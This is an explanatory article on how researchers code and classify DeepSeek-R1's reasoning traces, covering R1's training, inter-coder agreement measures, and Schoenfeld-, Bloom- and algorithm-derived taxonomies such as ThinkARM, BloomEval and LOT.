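# Taxonomies of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces

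## What an open trace is and how it is coded

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Researchers call it a reasoning model because, before it answers, it generates a long text working through the problem, called the reasoning trace. R1's traces are open, meaning that anyone who runs the model can read them in full, and researchers soon began to divide them into parts. The best-known scheme divides a trace into four stages, from a definition of the problem to a final decision. Other schemes use more categories, label single sentences, or use an algorithm to find the categories.

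### What R1's output looks like

In R1's raw output, the trace sits between a pair of "think" tags, and the answer for the user follows the closing tag. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) prints a short example in full. The question, from a collection of school word problems called GSM8K, is how many bolts of fiber a robe takes in total if it needs 2 bolts of blue fiber and half that much white fiber.

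The trace opens by repeating the question, with the remark "I'm not super confident with these kinds of problems". It then works out that half of 2 is 1 and that the total is 3. After solving the problem, it repeats the calculation in a paragraph beginning with "Wait". The next two paragraphs check whether "half that much" could mean half of something else, then half of the total. Every pass gives 3 again. The trace ends with a sentence expressing confidence, the answer and the closing tag. After the tag comes a solution in three numbered steps, without the repeated checks or alternative readings.

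The tags go back to R1-Zero, an earlier model from the same project. DeepSeek-AI's template, printed in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), had the model put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. Training rewarded outputs that followed this format, which DeepSeek says was partly for "facilitating subsequent analysis". An outsider can therefore tell exactly where a trace starts and stops, but its internal divisions are much less clear. Marjanović and colleagues found that R1's line breaks do not consistently match separate steps of reasoning, so they read traces by hand to find the recurring parts.

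### Why researchers chose R1

OpenAI had announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and withheld the traces. Its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), lists user experience, competitive advantage and the monitoring of traces as considerations. OpenAI wanted to be able to search traces for signs of problems such as manipulation, and reasoned that this works only if nobody trains the model to make its traces comply with company policy. It did not want to show users traces that had not been shaped by such training, so it gave them a summary written by a model. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison interpreted "competitive advantage" as a wish to stop rivals from training their models on the traces.

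Summaries of reasoning traces are of little use for coding. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page that covers models up to Claude Opus 5.5, explains that a different model summarizes Claude's traces. A researcher who counted sentences, repetitions or uses of "wait" in such a summary would be measuring how the summarizing model writes.

Marjanović and colleagues give three reasons for studying R1. It was the first highly capable reasoning model whose traces outsiders could read. DeepSeek had published R1's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and training procedure, though not its training data. Finally, R1-Zero had shown that reinforcement learning alone can produce long, self-checking traces.

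R1 is no longer the only choice for studying raw traces. OpenAI later released the weights of its gpt-oss models, and its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes their raw traces as intended for analysis and safety research. *Lie to Me* (2026) studied 12 open-weight reasoning models from 9 families, including R1, gpt-oss-120B and two OLMo models whose training data is also public. Claude Sonnet 3.7 has closed weights but returned its full thinking output, according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*. Otherwise, the large closed developers still withhold raw traces. Anthropic offers no setting that returns them, and many of its models return an empty field by default. OpenAI provides summaries on request, according to its *Reasoning models*, which covers GPT-5.5, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes the same arrangement for the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series.

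### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek made R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). It used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a rule scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. The score gave equal weight to a correct answer and the right format, which included tags around the trace. A program could check both, and it checked answers by comparing a mathematical result with the known one or by running code against test cases. Apart from the tags, the score did not depend on what the trace contained.

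For each question DeepSeek sampled 16 outputs and compared them with one another. The advantage of output *i*, which determines how strongly training favours or discourages it, is

A*i* = (r*i* − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

If all 16 outputs have the right format and 4 have the right answer, scoring right answers as 1 and wrong ones as 0 gives a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each correct output then gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the correct outputs more probable as whole texts, including any hesitations and rechecks in their traces.

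During 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its outputs grew longer. DeepSeek asked three experts for words that signal reflection, settled on a list including "wait", "but", "mistake" and "check", and found five to seven times as many of them at the end of training as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and surged after step 8,000. Counting these words was already a simple form of coding, with the single word as its unit. It is a flawed measure of reflection because "but" often signals none and longer outputs contain more of every word. The surge in "wait" also came close to step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum output length, and the two may be connected.

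R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 in four further stages. The *Nature* version of DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), reports scores after each stage.

| Model | Starting point | Training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Reinforcement learning on answer accuracy and format | 77.9% |
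| R1, stage 1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Fine-tuning on thousands of curated traces | 59.0% |
| R1, stage 2 | Stage 1 model | Reinforcement learning, with an added reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% |
| R1, stage 3 | DeepSeek-V3-Base again | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% |
| R1, final | Stage 3 model | Reinforcement learning on reasoning, helpfulness and harmlessness | 79.8% |

Fine-tuning means further training on chosen examples, which the model learns to imitate. For the first stage, DeepSeek sampled outputs from R1-Zero and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some traces in a natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek preferred traces that began with an understanding of the problem, followed by reasoning with reflection and verification, all in the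 first person. The order of parts that later readers found in R1's traces therefore resembles the order DeepSeek had selected for.

For the third stage, DeepSeek sampled many answers from the stage 2 model, kept only the correct ones, and discarded traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. That gave about 600,000 reasoning examples. Another 200,000 or so examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. DeepSeek then returned to the base model and fine-tuned it on the whole set, so the finished R1 learned from text generated by its predecessors but did not inherit their weights.

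In the last stage of training, DeepSeek used automatic checks for mathematics, code and logic, and reward models (models trained to score outputs) for everything else. The helpfulness reward model scored only the final answer, while the harmlessness one also scored the trace. OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid this kind of training pressure on the trace.

DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples to make distilled models, which learn to imitate another model's outputs, in this case including its reasoning traces. It fine-tuned six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on these examples. Many later studies use the distilled models because they are cheap to run. However, the models are not independent of R1, so imitation is enough to explain why their traces might have the same structure as R1's.

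### Think-aloud protocols

Psychologists were analysing similar texts decades before language models. In a think-aloud study, a person solves a problem while voicing whatever comes to mind, and the transcript is called a protocol. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon set out the standard defence of the method in a 1980 article and the book *Protocol Analysis* (1984). They argued that people can voice thoughts they are already attending to without changing the course of their thinking, although they may work more slowly. Asking people to explain or justify each step does change their thinking. The experimenter therefore asks them to talk but not to explain, then divides the transcript into segments and assigns each one a category.

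Some of the categories go back to *How to Solve It* (1945), in which the mathematician George Pólya advised students to understand the problem, devise a plan, carry it out and look back at the result. He did not present these steps as a record of what solvers do. Researchers later looked for such stages in protocols, and one outcome was Alan Schoenfeld's theory of problem-solving episodes. Marjanović and colleagues cite Pólya and later psychologists for a list of six stages of human reasoning, which includes a quick first response that is not among Pólya's four steps.

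R1's trace about the robe reads much like a think-aloud protocol, and the old methods for coding such protocols are easy to apply to it. But a person who stops talking can go on thinking, whereas a model generates each token of its trace from the tokens before it, so the trace is part of the process that leads to the answer. This does not establish that the trace describes that process accurately.

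### From a unit to a measured agreement

Researchers who code traces first choose the unit of coding, the piece of text that receives one label. It may be a sentence, a span of any length, a cycle (one complete pass at the problem) or a whole trace. The choice affects the findings. In the robe example, the first pass and the "Wait" paragraph each contain a sentence concluding that white is 1. A coder who labels sentences may well mark both as calculation, while one who labels cycles counts the second as part of a recheck.

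The researchers next write a codebook, which defines each category and gives examples and rules for doubtful cases. For a category such as "verify", coders need to know whether "Wait" counts on its own, and whether rereading the question counts or only redoing the arithmetic. Two coders then label the same trial set independently. Where they differ, the researchers usually rewrite the definitions and try again on fresh text.

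The plain percentage of matching labels overstates how well the coders agree, since some labels would match by accident. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose two coders each read the same 100 sentences and each mark 20 as "verify", with 12 in common.

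| | Coder B: verify | Coder B: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: verify | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Coder A: other | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The coders agree on 12 + 72 = 84 sentences, so observed agreement is 0.84. If each had assigned the same number of each label at random, both would choose "verify" for a given sentence with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and "other" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Agreement of 84% is only halfway between chance and perfect agreement here, because most of it is on sentences that both coders labeled "other".

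Kappa also depends on how common a category is. If each coder had marked 50 sentences as "verify" and 42 of them were the same, observed agreement would again be 0.84, but chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa 0.68. By the usual convention, which J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977, a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is considered moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, though they admitted that these divisions were arbitrary. Kappa also assumes that both coders labelled the same units. If they also had to decide where each span begins and ends, their agreement on the boundaries has to be checked separately.

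### Scaling up with an automatic annotator

Reading traces by hand is slow, so most large studies use an automatic annotator, a language model that applies the codebook in place of a human coder. Marjanović and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o their rules and some human-annotated traces, then had it label 400 R1 traces, 100 from each of four tasks. They inspected the labels afterward. Inspection catches gross mistakes, but it is a weaker test than independent coding because a reader who has seen a plausible label is inclined to accept it. Calculating a kappa for the annotator requires a person to label a sample without seeing the annotator's labels.

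How much agreement is enough depends on what the researchers want to claim. If coder A in the worked case is a careful human, coder B is an automatic annotator, and the case is scaled up to 100,000 sentences, the annotator would mark 20,000 sentences as "verify". The human would mark the same number, but 8,000 of the annotator's would be the wrong sentences. The errors would cancel out in a count of how often the model verifies, but a study of what the model does right after verifying would be looking at the wrong sentence two times in five.

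## Schemes taken from the study of human problem solving

In the four-stage scheme of Marjanović and colleagues, a trace opens with a problem definition, in which R1 restates the task. R1 then makes a long first pass, called the bloom cycle, in which it breaks the problem down and reaches an interim answer. In the reconstruction cycles that follow, it reconsiders that first pass, and the trace ends with a final decision. Marjanović and colleagues arrived at these stages by reading R1's traces and noting what recurred. Other researchers started with categories that psychologists and education researchers had developed for people. This makes it easier to compare models with human solvers and avoids fitting the categories to a single model. The drawback is that the same category name can refer to different behaviour in models than in people.

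### Schoenfeld's episodes

Alan Schoenfeld, a mathematician turned education researcher, set out his theory in *Mathematical Problem Solving* (1985). He had videotaped hundreds of hours of students and mathematicians thinking aloud as they worked on unfamiliar problems. He divided the sessions into episodes, periods in which the solver was doing one type of activity, and distinguished six types. A solver may Read the problem, Analyze it by working out how its parts relate, Plan a solution, Implement the plan, Explore when no plan is in sight, or Verify a result. A seventh category, Monitor, came later and covers moments when solvers assess their progress.

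Schoenfeld paid particular attention to how solvers moved from one episode to the next. Many students who failed knew the mathematics they needed, but they began exploring as soon as they had read the problem, without analysing it or making a plan, and often pursued unproductive approaches. He attributed this to weak metacognitive control, meaning that they monitored and steered their own reasoning poorly. In 2013, Ana Kuzle similarly found that, among trainee teachers working with geometry software, those who analysed and planned first did better.

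In *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) review research on human problem solving to explain why they chose Schoenfeld's theory for coding R1's reasoning traces. They considered Pólya's four steps too coarse. Schoenfeld's categories came from watching people solve problems and allow for a solver who goes back and forth between them.

### A first trial on R1

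Li, Zhang and colleagues describe their September 2025 study as the first to apply the theory to reasoning models. They had R1 answer 1,385 mathematics questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. They then coded 38 of the responses by hand, two for each of the 19 skills in the question bank. These responses contained 915 paragraphs and 3,087 sentences.

Some sentences were hard to label. A sentence that plans how to check an answer, for example, could count as either Plan or Verify. The researchers therefore labeled both paragraphs and sentences. They first gave each paragraph one of three labels: General for the main attempt, Explore for a departure from it, or Verify for a check. They then gave each sentence one of the seven episode labels, so a sentence that plans a check became a Plan sentence in a Verify paragraph.

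Two of the researchers tried a draft codebook on five responses each and revised it, and three trained annotators then coded the rest. Li, Zhang and colleagues write that training continued until agreement between the annotators reached "a certain level", but they do not give the level. The best automatic annotator, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with the codebook and some examples, matched the human labels on 80.5% of the sentences in a test set made up of 30% of the data, a kappa of 0.76. With the same kind of prompt, it matched only 68.1% on the whole set, and the researchers do not explain the difference.

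GPT-4.1 also overused the Verify label. Totals from the published table of errors show that it marked 28% of the test sentences as Verify, while the human coders marked 20%. The humans had coded most of the extra sentences as Analyze or Implement. Using GPT-4.1's labels to measure how often R1 checks its work would overstate the figure by about two fifths.

In the human labels, the most common transitions between different categories were Read to Analyze, Plan to Implement and Explore to Analyze. Li, Zhang and colleagues see a strong alignment with human behaviour in these transitions. However, they did not code any human protocols from the same questions, and one would expect almost any worked solution to move from Plan to Implement.

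### ThinkARM

The same group reused most of its methods in a much larger study from December 2025, *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025). They call their framework ThinkARM, short for Anatomy of Reasoning in Models. They gave 15 models the same 100 olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH collection and gathered 1,500 responses, which contained 410,991 sentences. Seven of the models had open traces: R1, three models distilled from it, QwQ-32B, Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode. Five were ordinary models that answer directly. For the other three (Gemini 2.5 Flash, o1-mini and o3-mini), the researchers could code only the final response.

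ThinkARM adds an eighth category, Answer, for sentences that state a solution to the whole problem. It also drops the paragraph labels, because comparing models and counting transitions is simpler with a single unit of coding. The drawback is that the labels no longer show whether a calculation belongs to a first attempt or to an exploration.

Coding by sentence also narrows two of Schoenfeld's categories. In his theory, a student who tries one calculation after another without a plan is exploring the whole time. Under the ThinkARM codebook, Explore covers only the tentative sentences, such as "Maybe we can try...". If the model then carries out its proposal, those sentences count as Analyze or Implement. Monitor is mostly for short interjections with no content of their own, such as "Hmm" or "Wait." A sentence that opens with "Wait" and then returns to the wording of the problem counts as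 Read. ThinkARM's Explore share therefore measures how much of the text expresses uncertainty, and its Monitor share is close to a count of interjections.

Li, Fan and colleagues found that each category has its own typical vocabulary, with "maybe" and "suspect" prominent in Explore. They take this as a sign that the scheme picks up real differences in behaviour. But annotators were instructed in the codebook to look for words like "maybe" when assigning Explore, so some difference in vocabulary was bound to appear, which weakens this evidence for the categories.

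### How reliable the labels are

The researchers used GPT-5 to label the full set of sentences. It received the codebook, the problem and the sentences it had already labelled, and it had to give a short reason for each new label. They chose it after comparing four models' labels with human labels on all the responses to nine of the problems. They report 7,067 sentences in this hand-labelled set, but their error tables add up to 7,799. The accuracy figures fit if 7,067 sentences came from reasoning models and 732 from the other models.

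| Annotator | Accuracy | Kappa against human labels | Sentences marked Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human coders | – | – | 1,148 |
| GPT-5 | 86.3% | 0.83 | 1,249 |
| GPT-4.1 | 86.1% | 0.83 | 855 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.9% | 0.79 | 1,298 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9% | 0.76 | 1,409 |

The last column, summed from the error tables, shows why a single kappa is not enough. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 have almost the same overall agreement, but GPT-5 found nearly 50% more Verify sentences. If Li, Fan and colleagues had chosen GPT-4.1, they would probably have reported much less verification in every reasoning model. GPT-5's Verify counts are closer to the human ones, but it is also biased: it marked 21% fewer sentences as Analyze than the human coders did and 12% more as Implement, mainly because it mistook analysis for calculation.

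There is no figure for agreement between human coders, so it is impossible to tell whether 0.83 is about as high as the categories allow or whether two careful people would have agreed much more often. It is also unclear how many of GPT-5's apparent errors are on sentences that people would disagree about too.

### What fills a trace

Li, Fan and colleagues report the percentage of tokens in each category. Qwen3-32B is the clearest comparison with R1 because it can run with or without reasoning. The researchers also tested both models on 50 grade-school problems from GSM8K, the source of the robe question.

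| Category | R1, Omni-MATH | R1, GSM8K | Qwen3 reasoning, Omni-MATH | Qwen3 reasoning, GSM8K | Qwen3 direct, Omni-MATH | Qwen3 direct, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 3.5% | 21.8% | 2.9% | 6.5% | 6.9% | 21.9% |
| Analyze | 30.8% | 13.0% | 25.6% | 5.7% | 13.0% | 2.1% |
| Plan | 5.7% | 4.1% | 7.8% | 5.4% | 6.8% | 22.9% |
| Implement | 36.4% | 29.7% | 36.9% | 16.5% | 65.8% | 37.7% |
| Explore | 9.2% | 6.9% | 11.6% | 3.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
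| Verify | 10.2% | 8.2% | 10.5% | 55.9% | 3.4% | 0.0% |
| Answer | 2.9% | 14.9% | 3.0% | 4.2% | 2.8% | 13.4% |
| Monitor | 1.5% | 1.4% | 1.8% | 2.3% | 0.3% | 1.9% |

About two thirds of R1's text on the olympiad problems is analysis and calculation. Qwen3's reasoning mode has a very similar profile, while its direct mode is mostly calculation. The reasoning mode still does far more calculation in total, with 4,767 tokens labeled Implement per problem against 1,742 in the direct mode, because its responses average almost 13,000 tokens.

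The seven models with open traces differ consistently from the five direct models in their shares of Explore and Verify. Explore makes up at least 9% of the text from every model with open traces and less than 3% from every direct model. For Verify, the lowest share among the open traces is 8.9% and the highest among the direct models is 4.8%. A low share of Implement is not a reliable sign of a reasoning model, because 41% of the tokens from GPT-4o, which answers directly, are calculation, only a little more than for R1.

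This compares two kinds of text as well as two kinds of model, because a direct answer is written for the user and a trace is working material. The visible responses of the three reasoning models with hidden traces contain less than 1% Explore, like those of ordinary models, so someone who saw only final answers could easily conclude that o3-mini never explores.

The three distilled models resemble R1, even the smallest, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Li, Fan and colleagues conclude that distillation passes on the structure of reasoning along with the answers. That is plausible, but Phi-4-Reasoning has a similar profile and learned from OpenAI's o3-mini, so models can resemble each other at this level of detail without sharing a teacher.

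On hard problems, verification makes up almost the same share of the text from R1 and from Qwen3's reasoning mode. On the easy problems of GSM8K, Qwen3's share rises to 56% while R1's falls to 8%. Li, Fan and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 checks more when the calculations are easy, but R1 evidently does not. They give only percentages for GSM8K, so it is not clear how much text Qwen3's checks take up. Still, a model's profile on one set of problems is a poor predictor of its profile on another.

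### The order of the episodes

Li, Fan and colleagues found the usual order of the categories by dividing each response into 25 equal parts and measuring where each category's tokens fell. Read drops sharply after the opening. Analyze and Plan decline more slowly, and Explore is also more common early. Implement peaks in the middle, Verify rises steadily, and Answer is concentrated at the end. Monitor is most common near the beginning and the end. The researchers call this sequence a "heartbeat", with phases of initialization, execution and convergence.

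Each curve is an average showing where one category tends to occur, so the curves can be smooth even if few individual traces move neatly from analysis to calculation to checking. The researchers compared seven fields, from algebra to number theory, to show that the pattern does not come from averaging over different kinds of mathematics. But that comparison gives only the total share of each category in each field and does not show the order in which they occur. Its figures for Monitor, between 5% and 13%, also do not match the model-by-model results, in which no model exceeds about 3%.

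They next looked for short sequences of labels that distinguish traces from other text. Their measure is mutual information, which captures how much knowing whether a sequence occurs in a text tells one about which group the text belongs to:

I(X; G) = Σ p(x, g) · log [ p(x, g) / (p(x) · p(g)) ]

Here X is 1 if the sequence occurs at least once in the text and 0 if it does not, G is the group, and the sum runs over all combinations of the two. The result is 0 if the sequence is equally common in both groups. Explore followed by Monitor scored highest in both comparisons, with 0.29 when traces were compared with the final answers of reasoning models and 0.25 when they were compared with the responses of ordinary models. Monitor followed by Explore scored almost as high. In these sequences, the model makes a tentative suggestion, writes something like "Hmm" or "Wait", and often makes another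 suggestion. Verify followed by Explore also ranked high, so a check often leads to a new attempt.

The measure records only whether a sequence occurs, so it favours sequences that turn up in long texts. Suppose 1 in every 100 pairs of neighbouring sentences is Explore followed by Monitor, whatever the model. A response of 20 sentences would contain at least one such pair 17% of the time, and a trace of 400 sentences would contain one 98% of the time. The sequence would then seem to distinguish the two groups even though both used it at the same rate. Ordinary models do write fewer tentative sentences, so length probably does not explain the whole difference, but the published scores do not separate the two causes.

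### Exploration and correct answers

Li, Fan and colleagues then examined which of these patterns are associated with correct answers. They fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the odds of a correct answer from a weighted sum of features, to 500 traces from five open reasoning models, including R1. The features included the length of the response, the share of each category and a count for each of the 64 possible transitions between labels. They used a technique called the lasso to remove features that added little. All features were on a common scale, so each weight can be converted into the change in the odds when that feature rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

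| Feature | Weight | Odds of a correct answer multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Explore → Monitor | +0.41 | 1.51 |
| Explore → Analyze | +0.31 | 1.36 |
| Monitor → Analyze | +0.28 | 1.32 |
| Total length | −0.36 | 0.70 |
| Explore → Answer | −0.41 | 0.66 |
| Explore → Verify | −0.45 | 0.64 |
| Explore share | −0.54 | 0.58 |

The researchers think a model's success depends partly on what it does after exploring a tentative idea. In their view, it does well if it pauses or goes back to analysis, and badly if it keeps exploring, checks the idea too soon or jumps to an answer. This would fit Schoenfeld's view that success depends on how a solver manages the move from one episode to the next.

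Problem difficulty could explain much of this. A model has more reason to write "maybe" on a hard problem and is also more likely to get it wrong, so a high Explore share would go with errors even if exploring did no harm or helped a little. The regression does not include difficulty, although Omni-MATH provides difficulty ratings. It does include length, which may be a rough proxy for difficulty because models tend to write more on hard problems.

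Difficulty explains the transitions less well. Hard problems should make Explore lead more often to both Monitor and Verify, but one transition has a positive weight and the other a negative one. However, this contrast depends on a distinction that GPT-5 often got wrong. Of the 445 sentences that human coders marked as Monitor, it marked 53 as Verify. The features also overlap heavily, since a trace with many Explore sentences will have many transitions out of Explore. A regression can give such features large weights in opposite directions just because they are correlated.

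About 50 features kept nonzero weight in the regression, which is a lot for 500 traces, and Li, Fan and colleagues do not report how well it predicts answers it was not fitted to. A better test would hold the model and the difficulty constant by giving one model the same problem many times and comparing its correct traces with its incorrect ones. Even then, only experiments that alter the steps themselves could show that pausing after a tentative idea causes better answers.

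### What shortened models leave out

Long traces take a lot of compute, so several groups have trained models to write less. Li, Fan and colleagues compared three such models with R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. L1 learns through reinforcement learning to keep to a length the user sets, while ThinkPrune trains under a token limit. The third, by Daman Arora and Andrea Zanette, learns to adjust how much compute it uses to the complexity of the task.

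| Model | Average tokens | Tokens of Verify | Verify share |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 9,897 | 1,131 | 11.4% |
| Arora and Zanette | 5,312 | 528 | 9.9% |
| ThinkPrune | 4,054 | 339 | 8.4% |
| L1 | 2,437 | 170 | 7.0% |

All three cut verification by a larger percentage than they cut total length. L1 is the extreme case. Its responses are 75% shorter, but they contain 85% less verification and 83% less analysis, while the Explore share rises from 13% to 15%. A model made to answer briefly can therefore keep producing tentative suggestions while dropping many of the checks that might follow them.

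The researchers also found that L1 had lost many of the loops in which the baseline moves from analysis to a check and back, while ThinkPrune had lost fewer and Arora and Zanette's model very few. These scores again depend on whether a sequence occurs at least once, and the methods that remove more text show greater losses. The token shares are better evidence that shortening changes the make-up of a trace. The comparison does not show whether the missing checks were useful, and it does not report how the models' accuracy changed.

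### Benjamin Bloom's six levels

Two studies from 2026 use Bloom's taxonomy, named after the American educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom. It classifies kinds of thinking and was meant to describe what students should learn. Its revised form has six levels: Remember, Understand, Apply, Analyze, Evaluate and Create. The taxonomy is unrelated to the "bloom cycle" of Marjanović and colleagues, which is R1's long first pass at a problem and will normally contain several of these levels.

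Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2026), in *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy*, used Bloom's levels to code traces from R1 and six other reasoning models on three sets of mathematics problems. The levels group behaviours differently from Schoenfeld's categories. Repeating a question word for word is Remember and rephrasing it is Understand, though Schoenfeld's scheme would class both as Read. Recalling a theorem is also Remember, but would be Analyze in Schoenfeld's scheme.

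They also use a different unit of coding, a step of any length, to avoid splitting one piece of thinking across several sentences. Their automatic annotator, Llama-3.3-70B, first divided each trace into steps and then labelled them. Two people independently labelled 1,633 of these steps. Their kappa with each other was 0.89, and the annotator's kappa with them was 0.92 and 0.91. The agreement between the two people suggests that people can apply the levels consistently, and the two Schoenfeld studies lack such a human baseline. However, the two coders only labelled the steps and did not have to find the boundaries between them. One of the researchers checked the boundaries by looking through 50 samples.

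In R1's traces, 33% of the steps were Apply, 24% Understand, 19% Evaluate, 13% Analyze and 12% Remember, with almost no Create. Steps typically went from remembering and understanding to applying and then evaluating, which broadly agrees with ThinkARM's result that calculation comes in the middle and checking increases towards the end. R1 stood out because its share of Understand stayed high throughout the trace. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues take this to mean that R1 keeps reinterpreting the problem after other models have moved on to carrying out a solution.

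Some other models look different under the two schemes. Phi-4-Reasoning is ordinary in ThinkARM but an outlier here, with 28% of its steps in Remember. In the traces that were inspected, it often ends by restating its intended answer and the required format over and over. The distilled models also vary more here, with Evaluate making up 21% of the steps in the 1.5-billion-parameter model but only 9% in the version built on Llama. The two studies used different problems and units, so it is hard to say how much of the disagreement comes from the categories.

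Harder problems led to relatively less Apply and more Analyze. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues also tested two tasks outside mathematics, one on logical fallacies and one on the order of adjectives. Apply was much less common in both, as one would expect when there is little to calculate, but Evaluate still became more common towards the end of the traces.

Their analysis of correct answers is more careful than ThinkARM's. They used 9,132 traces, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones for every combination of model and problem set, so that a strong model or an easy set could not produce the result. They also tested their regression on held-out traces. Length was the strongest sign of a wrong answer, and a move from Apply to Evaluate was the strongest sign of a right one. Given one correct and one incorrect trace, the full regression ranks the correct one higher 68% of the time, compared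 with 61% for length alone and 50% for guessing. The structure of a trace therefore adds a little information beyond its length, but problems within one set still differ in difficulty, which could account for part of that gain.

Duan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *BloomEval*, use the levels to judge traces as well as describe them. Their benchmark has 94,602 mathematics problems, each labelled with the level of thinking it requires. They generated 20,000 of the problems with OpenAI's o1. Three language models did most of the labelling, with an average kappa of 0.81 against experts. The researchers assume that good reasoning moves up through the levels in order, and look for three kinds of fault. In a "hierarchy break" the trace never reaches the required level, in a "hierarchy jump" it skips a level on the way, and in "overthinking" it goes beyond the level the problem needs.

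On a test set of 1,000 problems, R1 had hierarchy breaks in 9% of its correct answers and 25% of its incorrect ones, and overthinking in 7% and 23%. Duan and colleagues conclude that badly structured reasoning often lies behind correct answers, and that structural faults are more common when the answer is wrong. But hierarchy jumps were more common in correct answers for 12 of the 14 models in the study, including R1, which made them in 16% of its correct answers and 13% of its incorrect ones. A jump may often mean only that the model took an easy step without writing it out. For models with hidden traces, such as o3, the missing step may also have been in text that the researchers never saw.

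## Categories drawn from the traces by algorithm

A researcher who codes traces with Schoenfeld's or Bloom's categories can count only behaviour that someone has already described in people. If a model does something that people rarely do, the coder has to fit it into the nearest category or leave it out. Four research groups have tried to avoid this problem by having a language model or a clustering algorithm propose categories from the traces. All four included at least one model distilled from R1, but none derived categories from R1's own traces.

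### Telling two models apart

In *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025) look for behaviours that distinguish one model's traces from another's. Their method, LOT (LLM-proposed Open Taxonomy), compares two models at a time.

1. An annotator, Llama-3.3-70B, reads both models' traces on the same question and describes how they differ. It knows which model wrote which trace, but only by a code name such as "Omelet", so it cannot draw on what it has learned about the models elsewhere.
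2. The annotator looks for these behaviours in 40 more pairs of traces. One version of LOT records only whether a behaviour occurs in a trace, and another counts the sentences that show it.
3. A logistic regression learns to predict from these labels which model wrote a trace.
4. The regression classifies new pairs. When it gets one wrong, the annotator sees the correct answer and proposes further behaviours, and the process returns to step 2.
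5. The process stops when 20 rounds in a row bring no new behaviour, or when it reaches a fixed limit.

Chen and colleagues applied LOT to 24,444 traces from 12 open models, on five sets of problems in mathematics, science and code. They measured accuracy on held-out questions, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was between 80% and 93% for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-32B, the pair that differed most in size. It fell as the models got closer in size and was also lower for models built on the same base model.

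For comparison, the annotator labelled the same traces with four behaviours that Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues had defined in advance: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backward from the goal. The following are the published average accuracies for AceReason-Nemotron-14B against five other models on all five problem sets.

| Behaviours | Whether each occurs | How many sentences show it |
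|---|---|---|
| Four fixed behaviours | 60% | 77% |
| Behaviours from LOT | 72% | 85% |

LOT's behaviours do better in both columns, but counting matters even more, since the four fixed behaviours with counts beat LOT's behaviours without them. These models therefore seem to differ more in how often they use each behaviour than in which behaviours they use. Counts also grow with the length of a trace, so part of the improvement may come from some models writing more. Some of the figures are rough because the test set for the AIME competition contained only 15 questions.

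### The differences LOT found

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3-32B more reliably recalled relevant knowledge and checked whether a method suited the problem. The smaller Qwen3 models more often revisited the same information or switched between hypotheses. Someone designing a scheme by hand might well have thought of these differences.

Other categories would have been harder to predict. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, both text-only models, sometimes "visualized" a molecule by writing out its structural formula. Seed-Coder-8B, which was trained to reason only on code, wrote a Python function for 20% of the problems in a mathematics set and then worked through its execution in the trace. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus kept checking that its answer followed the required format, much as Zoumpoulidi and colleagues saw in Phi-4-Reasoning. Chen and colleagues point out that a model in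 training earns a reward only if a program can extract its answer. ThinkARM's codebook would probably put these format checks under Verify, together with checks of the mathematics.

LOT describes differences between models, not the structure of a trace. A behaviour that both models show equally often does not help the regression, so it may never enter the taxonomy. The process also stops once it can tell the models apart, even if it has missed other differences. Chen and colleagues judge the labels by how well they predict which model wrote a trace, not by comparing them with human labels. An annotator could therefore consistently mistake one behaviour for another and still produce labels that predict the model accurately.

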